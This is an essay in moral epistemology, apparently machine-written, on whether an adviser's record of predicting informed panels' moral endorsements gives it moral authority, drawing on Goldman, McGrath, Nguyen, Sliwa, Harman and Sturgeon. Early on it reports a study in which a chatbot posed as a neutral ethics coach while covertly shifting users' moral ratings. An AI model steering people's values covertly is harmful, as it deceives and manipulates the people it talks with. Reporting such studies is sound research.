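# Whether Accurately Predicting Moral Endorsement Confers Moral Authority

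## What is being predicted, and what moral authority would be

Moral epistemology studies whether and how people can know what is right or wrong. Part of it concerns advice. People facing a hard moral choice often turn to a friend, a priest, a hospital ethics committee or, now, sometimes a chatbot, and they need some way to tell a good moral adviser from a bad one. Weather forecasters can be judged by how accurate their past forecasts were. Moral advisers can make forecasts too, about which moral judgements other people will accept once they have thought the matter through. Accuracy is harder to interpret here, because an adviser whose forecasts come true may know something about morality or may only know a good deal about people.

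Suppose an adviser, either a person or a computer program, writes down twenty verdicts. A verdict is a claim that some act, rule or policy is right, wrong or permissible, for example that a doctor may not hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient at the family's request, or that a city may ban private cars from its centre. Next to each verdict the adviser writes an endorsement forecast, a prediction that a panel of ordinary people will endorse the verdict a year from now. To endorse a verdict is to accept it as correct, not merely to like it or go along with it, and the panel endorses a verdict when most of its members do. A notary seals the list. During the year the panel members receive the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side of all twenty questions, and have time to think and argue. They never see the list or meet the adviser. At the end of the year they vote, and the notary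 unseals the list. The panel has endorsed nineteen of the twenty verdicts.

The notary matters because it establishes that the forecasts existed before the vote. That makes the score a prospective record, which is harder to achieve than a good fit with opinions everyone already knows. The panel's isolation matters because an adviser with no access to the panel cannot manufacture the agreement it predicted. Chatbots appear able to influence moral judgments in this way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), one chatbot was instructed to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and to shift the user's rating of an immoral event, on a scale from 1 to 9, within five minutes. It was told to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, and never to state the direction. If an adviser were free to hold such conversations with the panel,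 part of its score of nineteen would be due to persuasion.

### The forecast, the verdict and the demand for deference

Let V stand for any one of the twenty verdicts. "People will endorse V" is a prediction about a group of people, and we can test it by counting how many of them endorse V. "V is right" is a moral claim about something like lying to patients or banning cars, not about the panel. "You should accept V because the adviser says so" is a claim about a listener's reasons. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, though a score of nineteen out of twenty makes it easy to infer one from another.

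A forecast of public opinion can be accurate without being a correct moral verdict, as shifts in opinion show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology, the dominant view in the United States and Europe was until recently that homosexuality is morally impure, and is now that gay sex is not inherently so. Someone who predicted majority opinion two generations ago and someone who predicts it today could both have excellent records while holding contradictory verdicts. Unless right and wrong are relative to a time and place, as moral relativists think, one of them was mistaken about morality despite predicting opinion well. As the philosopher Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism*, people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is.

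Having reason to defer to someone is also separate from that person being right. A patient has good reason to believe a competent doctor's diagnosis even in the rare case when it is wrong. Someone who picks moral opinions by tossing a coin gives nobody a reason to listen, even though some of those opinions will be right.

### Two scores

The figure of nineteen out of twenty also measures two things at once. It is the share of the adviser's verdicts that the panel endorsed, and it is the share of the adviser's forecasts that came true. Write eᵢ = 1 if the panel endorses verdict i and 0 if it rejects it, and fᵢ = 1 if the adviser forecast endorsement and 0 if it forecast rejection. Over n verdicts:

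endorsement share = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

forecast accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − eᵢ|

The two formulas give the same number in the example only because the adviser forecasts endorsement every time, which makes every fᵢ equal to 1 and each term |fᵢ − eᵢ| equal to 1 − eᵢ. But an adviser can hold a verdict and expect people to reject it.

| Adviser | Forecast for its own 20 verdicts | What the panel does | Verdicts endorsed | Forecasts correct |
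|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser of the example | endorsement of all 20 | endorses 19 | 95% | 95% |
| A realistic dissenter | rejection of all 20 | rejects 19 | 5% | 95% |
| A needlessly gloomy conformist | rejection of all 20 | endorses 19 | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the dissenter holds the opposite of the original adviser's verdict on each of the twenty questions and expects the panel to side against her every time. If the panel always endorses one side or the other, she and the adviser make the same twenty predictions and get the same nineteen right. But wherever one of them is right about morality, the other is wrong, so forecasting accuracy alone cannot favour the adviser's verdicts over hers. Anything that does favour them has to come from the other score, the panel's agreement with the adviser, and its weight depends on how good a guide the panel is to morality.

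MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* describes a similar real case, in which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of respondents would say yes. The capital is Harrisburg. Most people who thought it was Philadelphia expected others to agree, and many who knew it wasn't also expected a large majority to say yes. Because people with opposite answers made the same forecast, the forecast alone couldn't show who was right. The researchers then picked the answer that proved more popular than people had predicted, which cut errors by 21.3 percent compared with a simple majority vote. Their questions ranged from state capitals to dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, all subjects where someone can eventually look up the answer.

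### Immediate, informed and idealized endorsement

"People will endorse V" is still incomplete, because it doesn't specify under what conditions. Immediate endorsement is a person's acceptance of a verdict on first hearing it. Informed endorsement is the acceptance of actual people who have had the relevant facts, the arguments and some time to consider them. Idealized endorsement is the acceptance a person would give with perfect information and reasoning.

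A verdict might win immediate endorsement and lose it later for ordinary reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces many moral disagreements to disputes about non-moral facts, such as the effects of an economic policy, or to things that distort judgement, such as personal bias or fear. Someone with a strong wish for vengeance may be unable to judge capital punishment fairly. Learning the facts and taking time to cool off can help with both problems, but people may still disagree afterwards. Two people may agree that executions deter nobody and still disagree about capital punishment because one of them thinks some crimes deserve death.

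Moral judgments can change even within a few minutes. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes interviews with people whose first answer to a moral dilemma differed from that of a group or an AI model. One had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI called the situation ambiguous and suggested that saving five people might be right. Another reread the question and concluded that their own answer had been the more moral one after all. Predicting these two people's immediate reactions would have been rather different from predicting their settled views.

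The panel's endorsement counts as informed because of the information its members received during the year, not simply because a year passed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes how AI systems should treat changing human preferences, considers whether a person would still support a course of events when looking back on it. It sets a limit on D(τ; θ), the person's dissatisfaction with the course τ as judged from θ, the state of their preferences at the end. This guards against satisfying a whim that the person will regret. But later preferences are not necessarily better informed, and a year of bad company or propaganda can leave people worse judges than they were.

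A study can observe immediate endorsement quickly and informed endorsement with more time and money, but nobody ever observes idealized endorsement. The panel's vote may be evidence of it, perhaps good evidence, but a second year of argument might have overturned three of the nineteen, and nothing in the first year's vote rules that out. This matters greatly for theories that define rightness as what people would endorse under ideal conditions, because the adviser's score counts only votes that took place.

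### Believing an adviser and obeying one

"Moral authority" can mean a standing to be believed or a standing to be obeyed. An adviser has epistemic authority when its word is itself a strong reason for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority, which calls this "theoretical authority", gives the example of a doctor, whose judgement about a diagnosis is a reason for the patient to believe the same. Practical authority is a standing to settle what others are to do. When a football referee blows for offside, for example, the striker has to stop even if he still believes he was onside. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, start from this contrast and define practical authority as authority over action as opposed to belief.

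We can trust another person's beliefs to different degrees. According to a review of Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher holds that another person's believing something always gives us some reason to believe it, though other reasons can defeat this one. When that person is an epistemic authority, a conscientious person lets the authority's view "stand in for" her own attempt to find the truth. Nobody needs to put predictions in a sealed envelope to give others the weaker kind of reason, so the adviser's nineteen successes matter only if they move it some way towards being an authority.

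People sometimes grant a machine the stronger kind of moral authority. One participant interviewed for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* said yes when asked whether the AI model, which had given reasons for its choice, knew more about morality than they did. Respondents in another group did not treat their AI as a definitive moral reference point. Both findings concern which advisers people trust, and people can trust the wrong ones.

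Even when an adviser knows better, a claim to practical authority needs further argument. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

### What realism and constructivism change

How much a true forecast could show about rightness depends partly on what rightness is. Moral realism here means the view that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or would think of them. (This is a strong form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), all realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, but only some add that these facts are independent of human thought.) If this strong form is true, the panel's vote and the rightness of V are separate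 facts. Anyone arguing from the vote to V's rightness must therefore show that informed people tend to recognize what is right, and Dancy warns that even careful and honest thought is not guaranteed to reach it.

Constructivism holds that moral truths are fixed by what agents accept, or would accept, from a practical standpoint or under a suitable procedure. Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them, whereas her opponents think a good procedure tracks facts that were already there. John Rawls similarly denies that people in his "original position", an imagined impartial choice of principles, get a clearer view of a prior moral order, since he thinks there is no such order (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's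 *Constructivism in Metaethics*). Other constructivists define moral truth without a procedure. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) begin from Sharon Street's formula, on which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, roughly the standpoint of a creature that already values things and has to act.

On any of these constructivist views, a forecast of the right sort of acceptance would be a forecast of moral truth, so the gap that realists see between the two would close. But the panel is made up of actual people given a year and a reading list, and no constructivist has proposed that their majority vote makes anything right. To treat the adviser's record as a record of predicting moral truth, we would still need an argument that the panel's endorsement comes close to the acceptance that determines what is right.

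Neither view is safe to assume. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, in which 62.1 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 percent towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, which about a thousand of them answered, 20.8 percent favoured constructivism and 5.3 percent favoured error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do. If error theory is right, there are no moral facts for an adviser to find, and the envelope can only have contained claims about psychology.

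### The question and the answers open to it

Suppose the adviser now gives a twenty-first verdict that no panel has considered. In nineteen of twenty earlier cases, it correctly forecast the informed endorsement of people it could not influence, and every forecast was fixed in advance. The first question is whether this record gives a listener good reason to believe the new verdict is right. If it does, the next is whether that reason is strong enough to make the adviser an epistemic authority on such matters, and whether the adviser also gains any practical authority.

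Two competing hypotheses explain the record, and both predict a score of about nineteen. According to the modelling hypothesis, the forecasts succeed only because the adviser represents how people judge. According to the access hypothesis, they succeed because the adviser tracks what is right, which people tend to recognize on reflection.

A sceptic who accepts the modelling hypothesis can conclude that the adviser's record has no bearing on whether the twenty-first verdict is right. An intermediate answer is that the adviser has no moral insight of its own but is still worth consulting. Its record makes it likely that informed people would endorse the new verdict, and if informed people are decent judges of right and wrong, that is some evidence that the verdict is right, though only as good as the panel's judgment. Someone who holds the access hypothesis will also claim that the adviser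 might be right even where the panel would be wrong, but a score that measures only agreement with panels seems to be poor evidence for that. Even a listener who believes the twenty-first verdict on the adviser's word could deny that the adviser has the right to decide what anyone does about it.

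## Why a record of predictions looks like proof of moral expertise

Most of us can't follow a structural engineer's calculations or a cardiologist's reading of a scan, yet we often choose sensibly between engineers and between cardiologists. A good record is one of the main things we go by. A listener deciding whether to believe the adviser's twenty-first verdict will naturally treat the nineteen correct forecasts the same way. Whether the listener should do so depends on why records are informative in engineering and medicine.

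### How laypeople check experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably prefer one self-declared expert to another. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions in the field, or none they trust enough to use. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and other appraisals by experts, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. But the novice apparently has to know the right answers to tell whether an expert has usually been right, and someone who knew them wouldn't be a novice.

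Goldman's solution is that laypeople may be unable to tell whether a statement is true at one time but able to tell at another. He calls a statement esoteric for people who would need expertise to tell whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can tell without it. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, laypeople can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they know no astronomy and have no idea what her method is.

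Repairs work similarly. A mechanic says that a certain repair will get the car running. The owner can't assess that claim when it's made, but later hears the engine start. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* adds the example of a weather forecaster and makes a small correction to Goldman. "It's going to rain tomorrow" isn't esoteric even when the forecaster says it, since everybody understands the claim and only has to wait to see whether it's true. An endorsement forecast is like the weather forecast in this respect.

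Goldman also points out that a lucky guess can answer a yes/no question, whereas a doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands probably knows something. The adviser's forecasts are all yes/no. Someone tossing a coin would get at least nineteen out of twenty right only about once in 50,000 attempts, so blind luck is an unlikely explanation, but the questions may have been easy. If panels endorse nine in ten verdicts of the kind on the list, and the votes are independent, someone who always forecasts endorsement has a 39 percent chance of scoring nineteen or better. So let's suppose that the votes on many of the twenty verdicts could easily have gone the other way, and that the adviser is good at forecasting.

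### Why morality seems to lack a check

Michael Cholbi (2007) argues that laypeople have no such way to identify a moral expert, which he calls the credentials problem. As Nguyen sets out the argument, a moral expert reliably gives correct moral advice, but recognizing advice as correct takes moral discernment. Listening to the adviser's reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes discernment too. So the only people who can pick out a moral expert are those who don't need one. Suppose a doctor hides a terminal diagnosis at the family's request and the patient dies peacefully without learning of it. Everyone can see that she died peacefully, but that doesn't tell them whether the doctor did the right thing.

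Nguyen thinks Cholbi's argument proves too much because it divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Most of us are somewhere in between. Nguyen imagines a friend, Samantha, who needs only moments to reach the moral conclusions that take him a month. If he has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can reasonably take her word for it. In another case, an academic adviser called Scott keeps challenging Nguyen's considered views with arguments that Nguyen ends up accepting. This gives Nguyen a reason to think Scott is the better judge.

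Scott's record looks a lot like that of the adviser with the sealed list, since in both cases someone holds a view first and others later agree with it. But Nguyen comes to agree because of Scott's arguments, which he can examine for himself. The sealed list contained no arguments, and the panel never saw it.

Sarah McGrath worries more about how people who disagree could settle who the experts are. In a 2008 paper quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, she says that experts are easiest to identify where we have an independent check, an uncontroversial way of telling who is getting things right. She thinks we have none for morality. In 2011 she added, in a line Nguyen quotes, that we have "no analogue to an eye exam" for finding out whose moral vision is askew. McGrath finds this awkward for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011).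 If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we'd expect some people to be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

Nguyen points out that Cholbi asks whether one person in need of advice could ever find a good adviser, while McGrath wants what Nguyen calls a public license, a way of identifying experts that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute would all accept. Nguyen thinks individuals can sometimes find good advisers, but that nobody can establish a public license while serious moral disagreement lasts. Cholbi argues in later work that what it takes to be a moral expert depends on moral theory, which would make it even harder for people with rival theories to agree on who the experts are.

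According to Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath's second reason for doubt is that philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without converging on answers. This is less true in some areas than in others. In *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe the ethicists in their own department, who advise hospital staff and families on difficult cases. These ethicists hold different moral theories (one refuses to commit to any) and trained in very different places, yet they agree about the vast majority of cases. Their agreement is some evidence of skill, though they also share a profession with settled starting points, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

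Under pressure from Nathan King, McGrath conceded that we aren't entirely helpless in judging moral advisers, since abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. Laypeople can often spot this kind of bias without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Sherman admits that no independent check shows money distorting moral views, but it distorts so many other views that it seems safe to infer that it distorts moral ones too. Evidence of bias can therefore discredit an adviser, but an unbiased adviser may still be unreliable, because people with nothing to gain also make moral mistakes.

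Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognize other experts in it. Such a field must offer no test of expertise that an inexpert person can use, and it must have no link to another field that does offer one. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Laypeople can't judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor has failed. Morality plausibly meets both. An immoral person wouldn't recognize good moral advice, and no non-moral field seems to depend on moral results the way nuclear engineering depends on physics. Nguyen calls morality a likely candidate but doesn't try to prove that it qualifies.

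If it does qualify, people with bad values are likely to choose bad advisers, because they use those values to choose them. Nguyen's example is a man who admires pick-up artists. He takes them as his moral guides, they encourage him to lie to and manipulate women, and their approval makes him more confident that he was right to admire them. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber". It can happen even to someone who sincerely tries to check his views against those of people he considers wise. Someone with equally bad judgement about mechanics would eventually discover his mistake, because his car still wouldn't start.

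### Later endorsement as the missing check

The sealed list seems to supply the independent check that McGrath found missing in morality. The panel's vote is public and the notary sealed the list beforehand, so anyone who can count can compare the two. A Klansman and a civil rights lawyer would both count nineteen matches. The list also seems to offer a way out of Nguyen's echo chamber, since the listener would choose an adviser by its score and not by how far it shares the listener's values.

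But the Klansman and the lawyer have agreed only that the adviser predicted the panel's vote. A weather forecaster makes claims about rain, and people can check them by seeing whether it rains. The panel's vote gives laypeople a way to test the adviser's forecasts of endorsement, but it doesn't yet test the moral verdicts, which remain as esoteric, or hard for laypeople to check, as before.

The adviser's accurate forecasts are not evidence for its moral views in the way that working reactors are evidence for particle physics. Nuclear engineers use the physics, and they would be unlikely to keep building working reactors if it were badly wrong. The adviser's forecasts, however, could be accurate even if its moral views were wrong, as shown by the dissenter who had the opposite verdicts and the same score. Any looser link between the forecasts and those views would have to depend on the panel's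 own reliability, which the adviser's score can't establish.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) gives an example that shows how easily ordinary advice mixes forecasts with moral judgements. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are wealthier than Sara's, to pay more. If she tells them that Tom's parents would be upset, they are relying on what Sliwa calls her "psychological acuity". But if they already know that his parents would happily pay, and still wonder whether it's reasonable to ask, they need her moral judgement. A perfect record of predicting how Tom's parents react would show that the friend has psychological acuity, but not that she has good moral judgement. The adviser's whole score could conceivably come from the same kind of acuity.

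Goldman's analysis of agreement between experts makes it possible to say how much the adviser adds to the panel. Let R mean that a verdict is right, P that the panel endorses it, and A that the adviser asserts it. The following ratio measures how strongly P and A together support R:

Pr(P and A | R) / Pr(P and A | not R) = [Pr(P | R) / Pr(P | not R)] × [Pr(A | P and R) / Pr(A | P and not R)]

The first factor on the right is the weight of the panel's vote alone, and the second is whatever the adviser's agreement adds. If the adviser is equally likely to side with the panel whether it is right or wrong, the second factor equals 1 and the adviser adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A guru's blind follower is the extreme case, but the same result holds for people who agree only some of the time, as long as they agree equally often in both cases.

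Suppose the panel endorses 80 percent of right verdicts and 40 percent of wrong ones, which makes the first factor 2. The adviser asserts 95 percent of the verdicts the panel endorses and 5 percent of those it rejects, whether or not the panel is right. Once the panel has endorsed a verdict, the adviser's support leaves the ratio at 2.

The panel hasn't voted on the twenty-first verdict, so the listener has to rely on the adviser's assertion instead. The adviser would assert a right verdict with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. The ratio is about 1.9, slightly less than the panel's own ratio of 2. A listener who was 50 percent confident in the verdict should become about 65 percent confident once the adviser asserts it. That increase comes entirely from the panel's assumed ability to tell right from wrong.

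Nguyen's problem about bad values also recurs when someone chooses the panel. The Klansman accepts the count of nineteen but objects to the people on the panel, whether there were twelve or a hundred, and asks for citizens he considers decent and well informed. Lackey observes that someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection, because the group's beliefs shape how she reflects. A community's beliefs survive more easily when it is more insular. An adviser who forecast that community's considered verdicts might also score nineteen. The lawyer would rightly dismiss that result, but she would be using her own moral judgement to do so.

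Drawing a panel at random prevents anyone from handpicking its members, but someone still has to decide which population to draw from. Sherman, who supports same-sex marriage, guessed in 2014 that a significant majority of the world's people were morally opposed to it. A panel drawn from the whole world might have rejected a verdict that one drawn from a more liberal country endorsed, and we could not determine which panel to believe by counting correct forecasts.

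### Feedback from the lives of people who take the advice

One answer to McGrath is that the independent check comes from what happens to people after they take moral advice. Someone starts following an adviser's recommendation, and her life gets better or worse while nothing else important changes. People who know her situation use common knowledge about how lives go to judge whether the change suggests that the advice was correct. If they find that the adviser has been correct in a high proportion of cases, they infer that the adviser has moral knowledge, because this best explains the success.

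Suppose a woman in a small town hasn't spoken to her brother since they quarrelled over their mother's house. A neighbour tells her that she owes her brother half of it. She pays him, and within a few months the two families are eating together again and she has stopped lying awake at night. If the neighbour has advised thirty other people over the years, with similar results in most cases, the town could reasonably conclude that the neighbour knows something about what people owe one another.

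The townspeople need some moral judgement of their own to see that a reconciliation is good, but this judgement is very elementary and wouldn't have enabled them to work out who owed what to whom. So the proposal avoids Cholbi's dilemma, because people who need an expert may still know enough to recognize one. It suits a close-knit community where people know a good deal about each other's lives. It's harder to see how it could test a verdict on banning cars from a city centre, where thousands of lives change at once and for many reasons.

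Even in the small town, this check has problems. A nurse who rightly reports a colleague's fraud may lose her job and most of her friends, so the check depends on right conduct and a good life going together often enough. People have questioned that assumption at least since Plato's Glaucon asked why a man whose ring made him invisible should be just. An adviser's clients may also do well in ways that harm others, so observers would have to look at everyone the advice affected. And the neighbour might be very good at telling what makes families happy but know much less about what their members owe each other. In a case like the inheritance, both kinds of knowledge would lead to the same advice, so her success alone doesn't show which one she has.

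Still, if the whole town had applauded the neighbour's advice and the family had then fallen apart, the outcome would have given the town a reason to reconsider. When a panel endorses a mistaken verdict, the adviser who predicted the endorsement just gets another point. Approval is much easier to score, though, because anyone can count votes, whereas observers have to interpret a change in someone's life and might disagree about whether it was an improvement.

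Watson and Guidry-Grimes find both kinds of feedback inadequate in hospitals. They borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is immediate and closely related to skill, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or distorted. Surgery is a kind environment because a surgeon can usually tell whether an operation has fixed the problem. Clinical ethics is a wicked one because the ethicist has to weigh, among other things, what the treatment should aim for. Measures such as the length of a patient's stay can mislead, and Watson and Guidry-Grimes also warn against relying on compliments and satisfaction reports. The sealed list is better than a satisfaction survey in some ways, since the panel never met the adviser and has no reason to be polite. But it shares the survey's main weakness, because nobody has shown that approval correlates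 with moral skill.

### Whether we need an independent check

Sliwa replies to McGrath that the demand for an independent check is too strong, because our own moral judgement couldn't meet it either. If the lack of such a check were reason enough to distrust an adviser, it would also be reason enough to distrust ourselves, and we would have to give up far more than moral advice.

She also describes people who seem reasonable in trusting someone else's judgement without first asking to see a prospective record. Susan suspects that her friends are bullying a new girl in her class, but she knows she's inclined to make excuses for them, so she asks somebody else. Anna can't always tell whether her own emails are rude, so she asks a friend with a better ear for it. Sliwa compares the friend's skill to reading X-rays, where someone who has seen many can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch.

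I find this convincing as a reply to Cholbi, but less so as a reply to McGrath.

 

The reply shows that a person can reasonably trust an adviser without a neutral test. But Susan has to use her own sense of who is fair-minded to decide whom to ask, just as the admirer of pick-up artists did. Two people with opposed values could each follow Sliwa's advice sensibly and end up trusting opposite advisers, with no way to show each other who had chosen better. McGrath wanted a check that would settle such disputes, but the panel's vote settles them only for people who already trust the panel.

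## The argument that the record shows only skill at modelling people

Even a listener who trusts the panel, and consults the adviser as a guide to how it would vote, need not credit the adviser with moral insight of its own. A sceptic can go further and argue that the nineteen correct forecasts give nobody a reason to credit it with any:

1. The record consists entirely of facts about what people endorsed and what the adviser forecast.
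2. A good model of how people judge explains those facts fully.
3. An explanation that also credits the adviser with moral knowledge predicts nothing further.
4. So the record gives no support to the claim that the adviser has moral knowledge.

The sceptic needs a principle about evidence to get from the premises to the conclusion. Lecture notes from Harvard University (2022) state a suitable one: X is evidence for Y, in the relevant sense, if and only if Y is part of the best explanation of X. The townspeople who credited their neighbour with moral knowledge also reasoned this way.

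Premise 1 is hard to deny. The envelope held twenty verdicts with a forecast beside each, and the notary only counted votes. A listener who read the verdicts and found them wise would be relying on her own moral judgement, which she could have done without knowing the score. A moral relativist can object that if "right" means only "accepted in this society", then counting what people accept is counting moral facts. Anyone who thinks a whole society can be morally mistaken has to reject this objection.

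Premise 2 is plausible because people's moral judgements follow patterns that an outsider can learn. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, rated 464 moral scenarios. Its ratings correlated at .95 with those of human participants. The paper disputes that such models simulate human psychology, but the sceptic's argument only requires people's judgements to be regular enough for an adviser to learn the patterns.

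An example from arithmetic makes premise 3 easier to assess. A teacher can predict which answer most of her class will give to a sum by working it out and allowing for their usual mistakes. Someone who never learned arithmetic but has studied thousands of old answer sheets might predict it just as well. If both predict the class's answer correctly on nineteen sums out of twenty, we can't tell from their scores which one can add. A new type of sum might show the difference for a while, as an unfamiliar moral question might with two advisers. But someone who understood how the pupils think could predict their answers to the new sums too, including their mistakes.

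### What a score of nineteen favours

Suppose an informed panel endorses 80 percent of right moral verdicts and rejects 80 percent of wrong ones. (This figure is an assumption, since nobody can measure it.) One adviser, the tracker, never makes a moral mistake but knows nothing about people. It predicts that the panel will endorse whatever the tracker judges right and reject whatever the tracker judges wrong, so its predictions are correct whenever the panel is right, which should be about 80 percent of the time. A second adviser, the modeller, has no moral knowledge but predicts the panel's vote correctly 95 percent of the time.

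If an adviser gets each forecast right with probability p, and the forecasts are independent, then its chance of getting exactly nineteen out of twenty is:

Pr(19 of 20) = 20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p)

This comes to about 0.377 for the modeller and 0.058 for the tracker, so the score favours the modeller by about 6.5 to 1. A score of sixteen looks less impressive, but it would favour the tracker by about 16 to 1. (A poorer modeller, with 80 percent accuracy, would do exactly as well as the tracker.)

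A tracker that sometimes made moral mistakes would fare worse. Suppose it judges correctly 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent of the panel's. Its forecasts come true when it and the panel are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time. Given nineteen hits, the odds against such a tracker rise to about 22 to 1.

These odds depend heavily on how good the panel is. For a tracker that makes no mistakes, they are as follows:

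| How often the panel is right | Tracker's chance of exactly 19 hits | Odds favouring the modeller |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% | 55 to 1 |
| 80% | 5.8% | 6.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 27% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 95% | 38% | 1 to 1 |

So a listener can attribute nineteen correct predictions to someone who tracks moral truth only if she thinks the panel's moral judgement is very reliable. Even then, someone who only models the panel's opinions would be at least as likely to get that score.

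An adviser might also, like the arithmetic teacher, know both what is right and where the panel tends to go wrong. It would then forecast the vote correctly 95 percent of the time, as often as the modeller. The odds between the two are therefore 1 to 1 whether the adviser scores nineteen hits or any other number, and two hundred more forecasts of the same kind would not change them.

Despite the sceptic's argument, the record can still give some support to the claim that the adviser has moral knowledge. Suppose a listener initially thinks there's a 50 percent chance that the adviser is guessing, 30 percent that it's a pure modeller, 10 percent that it's a tracker and 10 percent that it has both abilities. Nineteen hits practically rule out guessing. The listener should now give the modeller about 72 percent, the adviser with both abilities 24 percent and the tracker 4 percent. Her confidence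 that the adviser has moral knowledge has risen from 20 percent to 28 percent.

But if she had known from the start that the adviser wasn't guessing, and had kept the other chances in the same proportions, she would have begun at 40 percent and ended at the same 28. In both cases she thinks the pure modeller is three times as likely as the adviser with both abilities, before and after seeing the record. The sceptic should therefore conclude only that the record does not distinguish an adviser that only models people from one that also has moral knowledge.

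It doesn't follow that the adviser lacks moral knowledge. A cardiologist's record of diagnoses is no evidence either way about whether she speaks Portuguese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a mental capacity is present. A model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, for instance. The adviser's case is slightly different, since it passed a test that moral ignorance wouldn't have caused it to fail.

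A sceptic might appeal to simplicity and argue that we should prefer the hypothesis that credits the adviser with less. Horn uses simplicity in a similar way in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*. Parents who believe they ought to look after their children would leave more descendants whether or not the belief is true, so we can explain why evolution favoured the belief without mentioning moral truth. Horn takes this as a reason to leave moral truth out of the explanation, but adds that he hasn't shown there are no moral facts. Similarly, simplicity is a good reason not to cite the adviser's moral knowledge when explaining its score. Whether the adviser has such knowledge is a separate question that depends on what else we know about it.

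Most adults have kept promises, comforted people and felt guilty, so we would need a special reason to think that a human adviser had no moral knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against carrying this assumption over to machines. We often explain a person's good performance by their competence, but a language model's successful answers in morally difficult situations don't show that it has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. A listener could therefore reasonably start with different estimates of how likely a human adviser and a program are to have moral knowledge, and still hold different opinions of them after seeing identical scores.

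### Whether moral facts explain moral judgements

The sceptic explains the record by the panel's psychology alone. But panel members may endorse a verdict because it is right, in which case moral facts would help explain the record. Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) is the classic argument that moral facts have no such explanatory role.

A passer-by sees some children pour gasoline on a cat and ignite it, and immediately thinks that what they are doing is wrong. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman accepts that both thoughts depend on what the person has learned, since someone without the right training wouldn't see a proton in a streak of vapor. But it's reasonable to suppose that there really was a proton in order to explain the physicist's thought. We seem to need only the burning cat and the passer-by's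 moral sensibility to explain the passer-by's thought, whether or not burning the cat is actually wrong.

Harman considers a case in which the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. He says their belief still explains what they do, and they could have had that belief whether or not it was true. He also compares ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see the number twelve, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly give it some support. He finds no similar need for basic moral principles in explaining observations.

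Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in 1985 with a test of explanatory relevance, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. An assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have obtained, and we could have explained it equally well, had the assumption been false. Suppose that the children burning the cat had not been acting wrongly. They would have had to be doing something different, because two acts can't differ in rightness if they are alike in every other respect. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, suggests that they might have been pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. The passer-by would not have thought that wrong, so by this test the wrongness of burning the cat is relevant to explaining why the passer-by thought it was wrong.

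Sturgeon also applies the test to a change in public opinion, which is closer to the panel's case. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the American anti-slavery movement would probably have grown more slowly.

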